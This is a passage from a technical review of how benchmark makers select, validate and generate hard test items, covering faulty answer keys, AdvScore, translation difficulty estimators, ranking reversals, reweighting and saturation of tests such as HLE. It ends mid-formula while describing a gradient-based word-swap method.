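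Selecting the questions that models fail keeps those with grading faults as readily as those with wrong answer keys. Reading the question and its key won't reveal a grading fault, so someone has to look at the models' answers. A language model can help. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the same 100 questions along with sample answers, 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid.

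Faulty items can also change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after an earlier revision of that test, a much larger change than any on HLE. This is probably because strong models make so few real mistakes on GSM8K that faulty items account for much of the difference between their scores.

If a strict filter keeps only questions that every panel model fails, the panel's answers no longer vary, and this check has nothing to correlate. A test-maker should therefore look for suspicious patterns in the full pool before filtering, or collect answers from a wider range of models afterwards. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones. Precision on GSM8K rose as they added models and developers.

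The method can also flag sound items. If a benchmark measures several skills, models that are good overall may be worse at one of them, and sound questions about that skill can then have negative correlations. The test-maker may want exactly these questions. Other cases are less clear. One item in the safety benchmark uses slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who works in technology, to test whether models will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores. The method can flag an item like this, but a person has to decide whether to drop, repair or keep it.

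### Hard for models, or hard for everyone?

Human answers offer another way to recognise a bad item. If skilled people can answer a question and models can't, it probably has a defensible answer. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn this idea into a measure called AdvScore. They first fit the item response model described earlier, with the highest possible score set to 1, to the answers of people and models together. The score for an item is then

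AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the fitted chance that skilled humans answer correctly minus the fitted chance that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above average for the group. The discount δ measures how much the fitted chances vary among expert humans, and is meant to penalise ambiguous items. The bonus κ rewards items that separate weak from strong respondents. Sung and colleagues define κ through an integral, but for this model it simplifies to 1 − exp(−a), where a measures how sharply the item separates them.

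If skilled humans have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly and skilled models have a 50% chance, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9, the AdvScore is 0.30/1.1 × 1.9, or 0.52. If humans have a 5% chance and models 4%, the same δ and κ give only 0.02, because the item is hard for both groups.

Sung and colleagues computed the average score for four English datasets designed to be difficult for models. They used answers from ten models, the newest from 2024.

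| Dataset | Margin μ | Discount δ | Bonus κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The models did better than the people on FM2 and Bamboogle, and both datasets had negative scores from 2022 onwards. TrickMe's score started high in 2020 and fell sharply. The score for AdvQA, the study's own dataset, declined least. Its questions were written with feedback from live models, and expert editors and quiz players cut 399 drafts to 182 by removing bad questions.

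AdvScore's discount for ambiguity is largest for items that separate experts sharply, rather than for ambiguous items. This is why the two datasets with the highest κ also have the highest δ. Sung and colleagues' example of an ambiguous question is "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. They explain that a is close to 0 for such a question, so everyone's fitted chance of success is about 50%. The experts' chances therefore barely vary, and δ is close to 0 too. AdvScore still gives the question a low score, because humans and models have the same fitted chance, which puts the margin near 0.

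The margin is therefore the main check, but it can also mislead. If a question's writer and the human experts share a misconception, a model that gives the true answer will be marked wrong, and the item will look ideal. Sound questions that very few people can answer, such as many of those in HLE, will have small or negative margins unless the human group includes the right specialists. Measuring the margin also requires many human answers. For AdvQA, Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 from 172 people.

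### Long texts and garbled texts

A translation test has no answer key that could be wrong, but its source texts can be garbled or longer than the test-maker intended. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* measures whether difficulty estimators tend to rate such texts as harder. The paper gives harder texts lower scores, so its correlations between score and length are negative, ranging from −0.61 to −1.00 for the practical estimators. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means that texts rated harder tend to have more of the property.

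| Basis for difficulty | Correlation with length | Correlation with errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| Artificial crowd | 0.63 | −0.04 |
| Language-model judge | 0.61 | −0.26 |
| Human ratings (oracle) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Every estimator favors long texts far more than the human ratings justify. The quarter of the pool that Sentinel-src-24 rates hardest would average about 0.84 standard deviations longer than the whole pool, by the earlier bell-curve formula. The quarter that humans rate hardest would average only about 0.28 longer. A test-maker could reduce the effect by sorting the pool into length bands and taking the hardest texts from each, much as quotas do for domains, but this would also discard the part of the length effect that reflects real difficulty.

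The estimators do not seem to simply select broken sentences. None clearly favors texts with errors, and some slightly avoid them, even though texts with more errors were slightly harder to translate.

But people had already vetted the WMT24 texts, so few of them were badly garbled. Proietti and colleagues acknowledge this and say they repeated the analysis on 40,000 unvetted segments from a crawl of news sites. For that larger collection, they report only how similar the selected texts are to one another, not their length or errors, so it is still unknown whether the estimators favor garbled text in a raw crawl. The estimators don't exclude all of it, since the WMT25 organisers had to remove garbled texts by hand after selection.

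### Searching for a metric's mistakes

When a quality metric guides the selection, its errors can make a topic look hard, just as chance can, but they recur with new texts. If a metric consistently scores legal definitions too low, averaging the scores of 25 texts on the topic won't correct the error. The more topics a search covers, the more likely it is to find those where the metric is most wrong.

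Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difficulty was a quirk of the scoring metric in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, the revised version of their paper on searching for hard topics. They used two metrics. GEMBA-SQA, which they used for their main results, prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro for a quality score. MetricX is a separate model trained to predict translation quality. They ran the search guided by each metric alone, then by the average of the two, and measured the difficulty of the topics each search found with both metrics. "Draws" are texts sampled and scored.

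| Draws | MetricX guide: MetricX / GEMBA-SQA | GEMBA-SQA guide: MetricX / GEMBA-SQA | Average guide: MetricX / GEMBA-SQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17.3 / 6.47 | 11.9 / 16.6 | 14.1 / 12.2 |
| 6,000 | 19.8 / 5.86 | 12.7 / 23.2 | 15.3 / 18.0 |
| 10,000 | 19.9 / 5.57 | 12.7 / 23.3 | 15.3 / 18.0 |
| 20,000 | 20.1 / 5.74 | 12.7 / 23.6 | 15.3 / 18.0 |

When MetricX guided the search, difficulty measured by MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1, while difficulty measured by GEMBA-SQA fell from 6.47 to 5.57. Xu and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the search was exploiting MetricX's errors. However, the fall is less than a point, and GEMBA-SQA difficulty had recovered slightly, to 5.74, by the end of the search at 20,000 draws. Topics found with GEMBA-SQA as the guide had a GEMBA-SQA difficulty of 23.6 after the same number of draws, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the two metrics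 disagree about which topics are hardest.

The values 17.3 and 6.47 are from after 2,000 draws, not from the start of the search. The paper contradicts itself on the starting values. The table's caption gives 3.56 for MetricX and 8.03 for GEMBA-SQA, but the text gives 8.03 as the starting value for MetricX. If the caption is right, the search guided by MetricX ended with topics that GEMBA-SQA rates as easier than the starting ones. If the caption swapped the two numbers, the final topics were still somewhat harder than the starting ones by both metrics, and the search was inefficient rather than misleading. The error is more likely to be in the text, because the caption names both metrics with their values, but the published figures don't confirm this.

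Under either reading, the search guided by GEMBA-SQA also raised MetricX difficulty to 12.7. This supports the view that its topics are hard for reasons beyond the quirks of one metric. The metrics aren't fully independent, though, since both may score unusual source texts too low. Perrella and colleagues found that trained metrics rely heavily on the source, and the MetricX search may have exploited this.

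Xu and colleagues recommend averaging metrics of different types. In their experiment, searching with the average achieved about 69% of the possible gain in GEMBA-SQA difficulty between the two single-metric searches, but only 35% of the gain in MetricX difficulty. This may be because GEMBA-SQA's scores vary more, which would give them more influence over a plain average. Dividing each metric's scores by their standard deviation would prevent this. An average can also hide disagreement between metrics. A text with difficulties of 40 and 0 has the same average as one with 20 and 20, so a cautious test-maker could use the lower of the two difficulties instead.

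Their other remedy is early stopping: one metric guides the search, which ends when difficulty measured by a second metric stops rising. With GEMBA-SQA as the guide, MetricX difficulty stopped rising by 6,000 draws, and the remaining 14,000 added only 0.4 points of GEMBA-SQA difficulty, so stopping there would have saved most of the draws. But MetricX difficulty never fell in that run, so the experiment doesn't show that early stopping prevents such a fall. Early stopping would be more useful with MetricX as the guide and GEMBA-SQA as the monitor. If the caption's starting values are right, GEMBA-SQA difficulty in that setup had already dropped from 8.03 to 6.47 after 2,000 draws, which would have been an early warning not to trust MetricX alone.

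Neither remedy can detect an error that both metrics share, and Xu and colleagues had no human ratings of the selected texts to check for one. To find such an error, professional translators would have to rate a sample of the selected texts mixed with randomly drawn ones, without knowing which the search had marked as hard.

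## Does a test of hard items still reflect general performance?

Even if every item in a selected set is sound and truly hard, the set can mislead someone who wants to know how systems do on ordinary material. Its scores are low by design, so 60% on a hard test does not mean 60% in everyday use. Whether the ranking carries over to everyday use is a separate question. Take a pool in which 90% of the items are easy and 10% are hard:

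| System | Easy items | Hard items | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 93.1% |
| B | 97% | 50% | 92.3% |

B leads by ten points on the hard items, but A leads by 0.8 points on the whole pool because it is two points ahead on the easy items, which are nine times as common. Both rankings are correct. If all failures are equally serious, A is the better choice for ordinary material, and B is the better choice for material that is mostly hard.

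### When a ranking reverses

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li gives a formula for this. If a test leaves out a share W of the pool, and D is A's score minus B's, then

D(pool) = (1 − W) × D(kept) + W × D(left out)

In the example, this is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The ranking reverses if the system that trails on the test leads on the rest of the pool by more than

(1 − W) / W × (gap on the test)

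Here that is 0.1/0.9 × 10, or 1.1 points, and A leads by 2. If the test keeps only the hardest 1% of the pool, a lead of just over 0.1 points on the other 99% is enough to outweigh a ten-point gap on the test.

Li also proves that when a test leaves out more than half of the pool, no test result can show which of two systems scores higher on the whole pool without some assumption about the omitted items. A mild assumption may be enough. If both systems are known to score between 98% and 100% on the easy items, they differ by at most 2 points there, so a system that leads by more than 18 points on the hardest tenth must also lead on the whole pool. Under the same assumption, even a 100-point lead on a test of the hardest 1% would not guarantee a lead on the whole pool.

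Easy items can still separate good systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the same five scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across each family of four related prompts. A set of hard items would not reveal these differences. However, Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because failing them would be surprising, so their figures may exaggerate how often models fail on simple tasks.

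High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models do tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. This result concerns benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show that tests of hard items are a worse guide to real work than other tests.

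### The hardest items are not the most informative

Item response theory has a measure of how much an item reveals about a system's ability. For an item that a system gets either right or wrong, the information is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the system's chance of success and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. With *a* at 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and 0.0475 when P is 0.05, about a fifth as much. A system that nearly always fails gives almost the same result whether its ability is slightly higher or slightly lower.

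The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. For 100 items, it is 0.20 if P is 0.5 on every item and 0.46 if P is 0.05. Reaching 0.20 with P at 0.05 would take about 526 items.

The formula gives the same value for P = 0.95 as for P = 0.05. Replacing the items of a saturated test with harder ones therefore makes the test more informative until systems fail about half of them. Beyond that point, harder items make it less informative. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was probably a poor test for comparing models when it came out, because most of them scored below 10%. It became better as scores rose, unless the average score comes from a mixture of questions that every model solves and questions that no model solves.

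An item's information also depends on its discrimination, *a*. An item with *a* at 2 and P at 0.05 has an information of 0.19, almost as much as an average item of medium difficulty. Items with faulty answer keys tend to have low or negative discrimination, so a very hard set with many of them is even less informative than expected from its success rates alone.

Researchers sometimes have to drop the hardest items to make a comparison possible. *FUSE* (2026) tests methods for picking the best of 50 answers to a question. It excludes every HLE question with no right answer among the 50, since no method could succeed on those. On the 649 questions used, a randomly picked answer was right 52.1% of the time, close to the most informative level. The methods still scored between 51.2% and 54.3%, so they probably differ little in quality.

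### Choosing items that separate systems

A test-maker who wants to rank systems can select items directly for that purpose. Zouhar and colleagues compared several ways to do this in the study that introduced PreCOMET. They took nine language pairs from the 2023 WMT contest, selected between 5% and 50% of the items by each method, and checked how well the ranking of systems by human ratings on the subset matched the ranking on the full set. Their measure of agreement gives more weight to pairs of systems that the ratings clearly separate.

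The table shows how many items each method needed to match a random subset. The first column is for selection after the systems have translated the texts, and the second is for predictions from the source text alone.

| Selection method | Using the translations | Using the source text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% |
| Hardest first | 85.0% | 106.9% |
| Largest spread in metric scores | 81.0% | 97.2% |
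| Difficulty multiplied by discrimination | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Metric ranks the systems as it does on the full set | 71.4% | 90.1% |
| Most diverse translations | 76.8% | 78.7% |

When the estimator used only the source text, taking the hardest items first did not reduce the number of items needed. The 6.9% increase is probably noise, because Zouhar and colleagues also report that this method's average accuracy was slightly above random selection's, though within random selection's confidence interval. Selecting for diversity cut the number of items by about a fifth even without using the translations, probably because raters can't learn which of two systems is better from an item that both translate identically.

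Hardest-first selection did better on summaries. On a set of 100 articles summarised by 17 systems, it needed 73.7% as many human ratings as random selection, while selection for diversity needed 88.7%. That set is small, so the methods may rank differently on other data.

Zouhar and colleagues advise against hardest-first selection, but mainly for other reasons. This method can disadvantage the systems whose translations helped to select the items, and hard texts tend to take longer to rate. In their data, difficulty had a correlation of 0.33 with rating time.

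WMT25 used both kinds of selection. The organisers sampled news, social-media and speech texts for difficulty, then collected every system's translations of the whole test set. Kocmi and colleagues compared each text's translations in pairs with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. Raters evaluated only the half with the lowest average overlap. If three translations of one text overlap by 90, 88 and 86 points, and three of another by 55, 50 and 45, the second text is the better choice for human rating.

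Raters evaluated texts that were both predicted to be hard and translated differently by different systems. Selecting texts this way probably makes the ranking of systems more precise for a given budget, but the average scores become less representative of performance on ordinary text. ChrF, the measure of how much the translations differed, also counts harmless differences in wording, so some of the selected texts may have many equally good translations.

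### How much do rankings change in practice?

Li compared rankings on four selected subsets with rankings on the sets they came from, using stored results for each item. The last column gives the range that covers 95% of random subsets of the same size. For MMLU, the random subsets also have the same mix of subjects.

| Subset | How items were selected | Pairs of systems | Pairs in the opposite order | Random subsets |
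|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (programming) | Rule about the scope of the task | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Human review | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | Difficulty for a panel of models, with other criteria | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept by MMLU-Pro | Panel filter, then a review | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |

On BigCodeBench-Hard, 8% of pairs changed order. Nearly as many changed order on random subsets of 148 tasks, so most of the reordering may come from the smaller number of tasks rather than their difficulty. On the MMLU questions, 9.4% of pairs changed order, far more than on random subsets.

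Most of that excess involved systems that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions changed order about as rarely as they did on random subsets.

To test whether difficulty alone could explain the excess, Li then drew random subsets with the same mix of subjects and estimated difficulty as the kept questions. For one group of 1,191 pairs of systems unrelated to the filter models, these subsets reversed 28 to 48 pairs, while the kept questions reversed 113. Matching the answer key as well, so that each letter was correct as often as in the kept questions, raised the range to 46 to 63. The answer key probably matters because a system that guesses scores higher when the letter it picks most is often correct. Difficulty and the answer key explain only part of the excess. The matched subsets were still up to about two points easier than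 the kept questions, and Li describes this analysis as exploratory.

These comparisons use items that the test-makers had and then dropped. For most tests, nobody has measured systems on the items the test leaves out. Li also audited ten benchmarks of other kinds, such as tests of product recommendation, and found that at least seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they were drawn from. Li could measure the effect on rankings for one of them, WN18RR, in which models complete relations between word senses by ranking possible answers. WN18RR covers 41,105 of 112,199 eligible senses, and the senses it leaves out are rarer.

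Li trained five models on the larger collection, added a simple baseline, and scored the same questions with and without the missing senses as possible answers. One of the 15 pairs of systems changed order. The reversal disappeared when Li weighted the missing senses to match the others in frequency, and it did not appear under another common measure. Li compared 15 pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the reversal could also be due to chance. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen but doesn't establish that reversals are common.

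### Why SMART filtering barely changed the order

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, reached a more reassuring result on three multiple-choice tests. They ran seven strong open models from different organisations on each test. They counted a question as easy if all seven answered it correctly with confidence above 0.8, and dropped a random 90% of the easy questions. They also dropped questions that all seven could answer from the options alone, and half of each group of near-duplicates.

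Filtering removed 68.9% of the items in ARC, a test of school science, 43.0% of those in MMLU and 34.3% of those in CommonsenseQA. The best model's score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, and the gap between the best and worst of 11 models grew from 20.1 to 31.2 points. Yet Kendall's tau between the rankings of 29 models on the full and filtered tests was 0.951 for ARC, 0.978 for MMLU and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA. A tau of 0.951 means that only about 2.5% of model pairs changed order.

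The rule for easy questions largely guarantees this result for the seven filter models. Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 questions and model B solves 88, and a test-maker removes 60 that both solved. A then has 30 of 40 (75%) and B has 28 of 40 (70%). The gap grows from 2 to 5 points, but the order can't change because both lose the same number of correct answers. Only the other two filters, or models outside the seven, can change the ranking.

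MMLU-Pro, by contrast, dropped questions that more than half of its eight filter models solved. If five models solve a question and three don't, dropping it removes a correct answer from only the five models' scores. This filter therefore removes some questions that distinguish the models, whereas Gupta and colleagues mostly removed questions on which strong models agreed.

The choice of models matters too. On MMLU, a tau of 0.978 corresponds to about 1% of pairs changing order, which is close to Li's 7 of 595 pairs for systems that scored at least 30%. The weakest of the 11 models that Gupta and colleagues list still scored 38.9% on the filtered MMLU, well above guessing. Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore disappears when both compare systems that can do the task. Neither result is much evidence about near-ties at the top, since tau includes pairs that are far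 apart as well as close ones.

Gupta and colleagues also compared test scores with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On ARC, filtering raised the correlation with Arena ratings from 0.783 to 0.845, while a random subset of the same size gave 0.774. The correlation rose by only 0.012 on MMLU and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. Removing easy questions may therefore bring a test closer to general preferences in some cases, but a clear gain on only one of three tests is weak evidence that it usually does.

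### Recovering the pool score from a random sample

A test-maker can keep a random sample of the pool beside the hard items and weight each result by how likely the item was to enter the test. If yᵢ is the result on item *i* (1 for right, 0 for wrong), πᵢ is the item's chance of selection and N is the size of the pool, the estimated pool score is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Suppose the pool in the first example has 900 easy and 100 hard items. The test contains all 100 hard items and 90 of the easy ones, drawn at random. Each easy item had a 10% chance of selection, so each one in the test represents ten in the pool.

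| System | Hard items right | Easy items right | Plain score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 89 of 90 | 67.9% | (40 + 890)/1,000 = 93.0% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 87 of 90 | 72.1% | (50 + 870)/1,000 = 92.0% |

The reweighted scores are close to the true scores of 93.1% and 92.3%, and they put A ahead again. But the order is partly luck. One more error on an easy item would lower A's score by a full point, and the standard error of the gap between the systems is almost 2 points if their errors are independent. With a larger pool, the sample would need about 2,000 easy items for the true gap of 0.8 points to be twice its standard error. A small random sample is thus enough to show roughly how systems perform in general, but not to rank two systems with close scores.

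Reweighting works only if every item in the pool has some chance of selection. As Li points out, no weighting of the kept items can make up for items that a rule always excludes. A test-maker who keeps only the top 1% by predicted difficulty therefore cannot recover the pool score. Drawing items at random, with a higher chance for those predicted to be harder, would make the test nearly as hard and still represent every part of the pool.

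The SMART-filtered tests partly meet this condition. Gupta and colleagues kept a random tenth of the easy questions and labeled them, so each can represent ten easy questions. But they removed the questions that models could answer without reading them, so the filtered tests can't be used to estimate scores on those questions.

### Comparing systems at equal difficulty

The other way back is to divide the items into bands of difficulty and report a system's score in each. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that an overall score is a weighted average of the scores in the bands:

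overall score = Σ p(h) × R(h)

Here p(h) is the share of items in band *h* and R(h) is the system's score on them. A hard test changes the shares but should leave the scores within each band alone. One can therefore take R(h) from the hard test and p(h) from the pool:

| Band | Share of the hard test | Share of the pool | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 85% |
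| Hard | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall | | | 71.0% on the hard test, 88.5% on the pool |

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on three sets of images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often a range of earlier models misclassified it. They then built harder versions of each set, with half the images chosen at random and the other half the hardest of the remaining images, and trained new networks on them. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, one network scored 69.05% on the hard version. Reweighting by difficulty gave an estimate of 76.42% for the original mix of images, and the measured score was 76.69%.

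The method works only if the test's items in each band are a fair sample of the pool's items in that band. In another version, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues required equal numbers of hard images from every class. For a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, this version gave an estimate of 78.75%, while the measured score was 74.97%. Quotas by domain in a translation test could cause the same error, unless the test-maker also calculates the weights separately for each domain.

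The correction can still work with a weak difficulty estimator. If the test-maker selects texts only by predicted difficulty and uses the same predictions to define narrow bands, the texts within a band are a fair sample, even if many of the predictions are wrong. The correction fails if a band has no texts left, as happens when the test keeps only the top 1%. Removing garbled texts by hand after selection also makes the sample less fair.

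Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing a score for each band instead of a single average. In the first example, this would show that A is better on easy items and B on hard ones, and readers could weight the scores by the mix of items they expect in their own work.

The bands can also show whether training for hard tests has hurt general performance. The simple network reached 43.24% on ordinary CIFAR10 images after training on an ordinary sample, but only 24.49% after training on a version with the easiest images removed and the hardest added. A large language model may not react the same way as a small image network, but the result is a reason to keep some easy items in a test that developers use as a target.

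### How long selected difficulty lasts

HellaSwag used BERT-Large to filter its wrong endings, and the test stayed hard for about four years. In 2019, BERT-Large got 47.3% of the questions right and people got 95.6%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, according to its technical report, leaving almost no room for improvement.

HLE's scores have risen faster. The table gives results without tools such as web search.

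| When published | Model | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% |

The February figure is from Zhai and colleagues, and the last is from Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*. Claude Opus 4.7 is no longer among the strongest models, so the best score in late 2026 is probably higher. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 40% on the original questions and 48.2% after Zhai and colleagues' corrections, so faulty questions account for most of the shortfall.

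Those faults also limit how far scores on the original version of HLE can rise. If about a quarter of the questions need correcting and models get at most a fifth of those right under the original answer keys, even a model that solves every sound question would score only about 80%.

Models already score near the maximum on other deliberately hard tests. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions from 2023, from its index because models had saturated it. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Some testers now select hard items from tests that were already hard. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results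 on a "hard subset" of the physics test CritPt v2.

A test filtered by model failures gets easier over time, partly because its questions were chosen only for what one generation of models could not do. Some of HLE's questions need knowledge or reasoning that is still rare, while others depended on weaknesses that developers have since fixed.

### Why a difficulty estimator ages

An estimator trained on human ratings has a similar problem, even when it selects new texts every year. For example, Sentinel-src will keep selecting idioms even if newer systems handle them well. It will also miss texts that cause new kinds of failure, because its training data contain few examples of such texts.

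By the earlier formula for selection from a pool, keeping the 10% of items estimated to be hardest lowers the average score by about 7 points when the estimator's correlation with true difficulty is 0.28 and the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the correlation fell to 0.14 and better systems reduced the standard deviation to 10 points, the same selection would lower the average by only about 2.5 points.

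So far, the decline from year to year seems slow. On the WMT24 ratings, the original Sentinel-src had an average tau of 0.175, compared with 0.182 for the version retrained on more recent ratings. Zouhar and colleagues trained their estimators on data up to 2022 and tested them on the 2023 contest, where the diversity estimator still reduced the number of ratings needed by about a fifth.

A change in the type of system may matter more than the passing of a year. Most WMT25 entrants used large language models, which have some failures of their own. Kocmi and colleagues found that these models sometimes copied the source text, lost paragraph breaks in long documents or answered in the wrong language, such as Swahili instead of Maasai. An estimator that gives each text one score for all target languages cannot predict wrong-language answers.

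Selection makes new ratings less useful for correcting an estimator's errors through retraining. In news, social media and speech, the WMT25 ratings cover only texts that Sentinel-src-25 had predicted to be hard. An estimator retrained on them would learn little about texts that Sentinel-src-25 wrongly predicted to be easy, so it could repeat the same mistakes the next year. Rating a random sample from the pool alongside the hard texts would supply the missing examples.

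## Is it better to write or generate hard items than to select them?

Selection can only find hard texts that someone has already written. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar and colleagues) argues that existing collections contain too few of them, and that selection misses any kind of failure that natural text doesn't trigger. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) adds that most natural sentences are easy to translate, so a search for hard ones has to cover a huge number of texts.

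The usual reply is that selected texts are real, so a system that fails on one has failed on something a person wrote. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, say that generated examples are often unnatural and far from real uses of translation. Their lead author, Vilém Zouhar, also co-wrote the papers on all three generators described below, so he knows these methods well.

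A large collection can contain many hard texts even if they make up a small share of it. If current systems fail on only 1% of a ten-million-text crawl, that is still 100,000 hard texts, far more than anyone could pay people to rate. The main obstacle is finding them, since text-only estimators predict difficulty only weakly. Scarcity is a better reason to write or generate items in languages with little text online. Failures that natural text never triggers may interest researchers, but they matter little to users.

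None of the three papers on generators compares its texts with texts selected to be hard, so generation and selection can only be compared indirectly.

### MT-breaker: edit, translate, repeat

MT-breaker, the method of Zouhar and colleagues, has a language model attack one translation system, the target:

1. The target translates a short real text, called the seed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the text and its translation, and edits the text to make it harder to translate.
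3. The target translates the new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are ten edited versions. Gemini receives the full history each time.
5. Two reference-free metrics score every version, and the method keeps the one with the worst average score.

The design follows interviews with seven translation practitioners. All seven had at some point taken text from the web and edited it, and six kept modifying an input after finding a small error in its translation.

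One run into Czech started from the seed "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." The method kept the third edit, which ends with "some unusual attitudes", a pilot's term for abnormal positions of the aircraft. The average quality score fell from 68.5 to 51.5, but part of that fall is due to chance. One of the metrics, a prompted language model, gave scores of 70, 62 and 60 in three later rounds, even though the English text and its Czech translation were the same in all three. Keeping the lowest of eleven scores therefore exaggerates the difficulty.

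The table compares two versions of MT-breaker against the unedited seeds and a simpler method, in which a language model writes hard texts from a prompt and the hardest of every ten is kept. Prompted language models assigned the quality and naturalness scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| Source of the texts | Quality of translations | Naturalness | Distinct topics | Texts human translators left untranslated |
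|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited WMT24 texts | 89.8 | 92.9 | 247 | 0.5% |
| Prompt only, hardest of ten | 73.9 | 54.2 | 131 | 4.0% |
| MT-breaker, starting from a seed | 67.5 | 82.7 | 262 | 1.5% |
| MT-breaker, starting from nothing | 45.4 | 29.8 | 148 | 28.5% |

A seed keeps the texts varied and fairly natural. Without one, MT-breaker produces much harder texts on fewer topics, and many are too contrived to use. Human translators left 53% of these texts untranslated for German but only 4% for Czech, so the share may depend on the individual translator as well as on the texts. The prompt-only method tended to produce tongue-twisters, such as one that begins "The grizzled grackle, having grabbled a grub".

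Human raters found a much smaller effect than the metrics did. Professionals rated Czech and German translations of texts aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average human score fell 2.7 points, from 68.0 on the seeds to 65.3 on the edited versions, compared with a drop of 17.8 on the prompted metric. By comparison, keeping the quarter of the WMT24 texts that Sentinel-src-24 rated hardest lowered the average human score by 5.3 points. The raters, systems and languages were different, so this is only a hint, but it gives no reason to think that editing real texts beats selecting them. Generating texts from scratch lowered the human score by 13.1 points, excluding texts that translators skipped.

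The edited texts were also nearly as hard for people. Human translations of them scored 67.2, less than two points above Gemini's. A text that is about equally hard for professionals and machines is of little use for finding out what machines in particular get wrong.

Texts generated to be hard for one system or language are also hard for others, but less so. Seeded texts aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its score on the automatic metrics by 11.9 points. They lowered Google Translate's score by 10.8 points, Gemma 3's by 7.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 6.6. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which played no part in generating any of the texts, fell by 5.8 points. Texts aimed at Czech lowered scores by 17.2 points for Czech and 7.1 for German.

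Zouhar and colleagues also tried aiming texts at four systems at once. They conclude that this captures a more general kind of difficulty, because the texts were harder for o4-mini too. Their figures support this conclusion only for the prompt-only method. With seeded MT-breaker, o4-mini scored 85.2 on the texts aimed at four systems and 84.8 on those aimed at Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

They warn against comparing systems on a set built to break one of them, because the set would penalise that system much as filtering penalises the model used as the filter. They suggest instead building a separate set against each system and comparing the scores as a measure of worst-case performance.

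### Replacing words by following a gradient

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, attack the difficulty estimator, Sentinel-src, instead of a translation system. Sentinel-src is a neural network, so a program can use its gradient to estimate how replacing a word would change the predicted score. A lower score means a harder text. If the gradient is 0.03 for the current word, "report", and −0.10 for "plate" in the same position, replacing "report" with "plate" should lower the score by about 0.13.

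The search keeps about 50 versions of a text and improves them in rounds. In each round, the program:

1. calculates the gradient for every position and every word in the vocabulary;
2. shortlists the 200 most promising swaps;
3. makes 64 new versions of each text, each with one swap;
4. scores all the new versions and keeps the best, plus 15 random ones for variety.

If the score contained nothing but predicted difficulty, the search would produce nonsense, because nonsense is hard to translate. Kalikman and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of three terms:

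L = D − 20 log P + 50 (1 − c)

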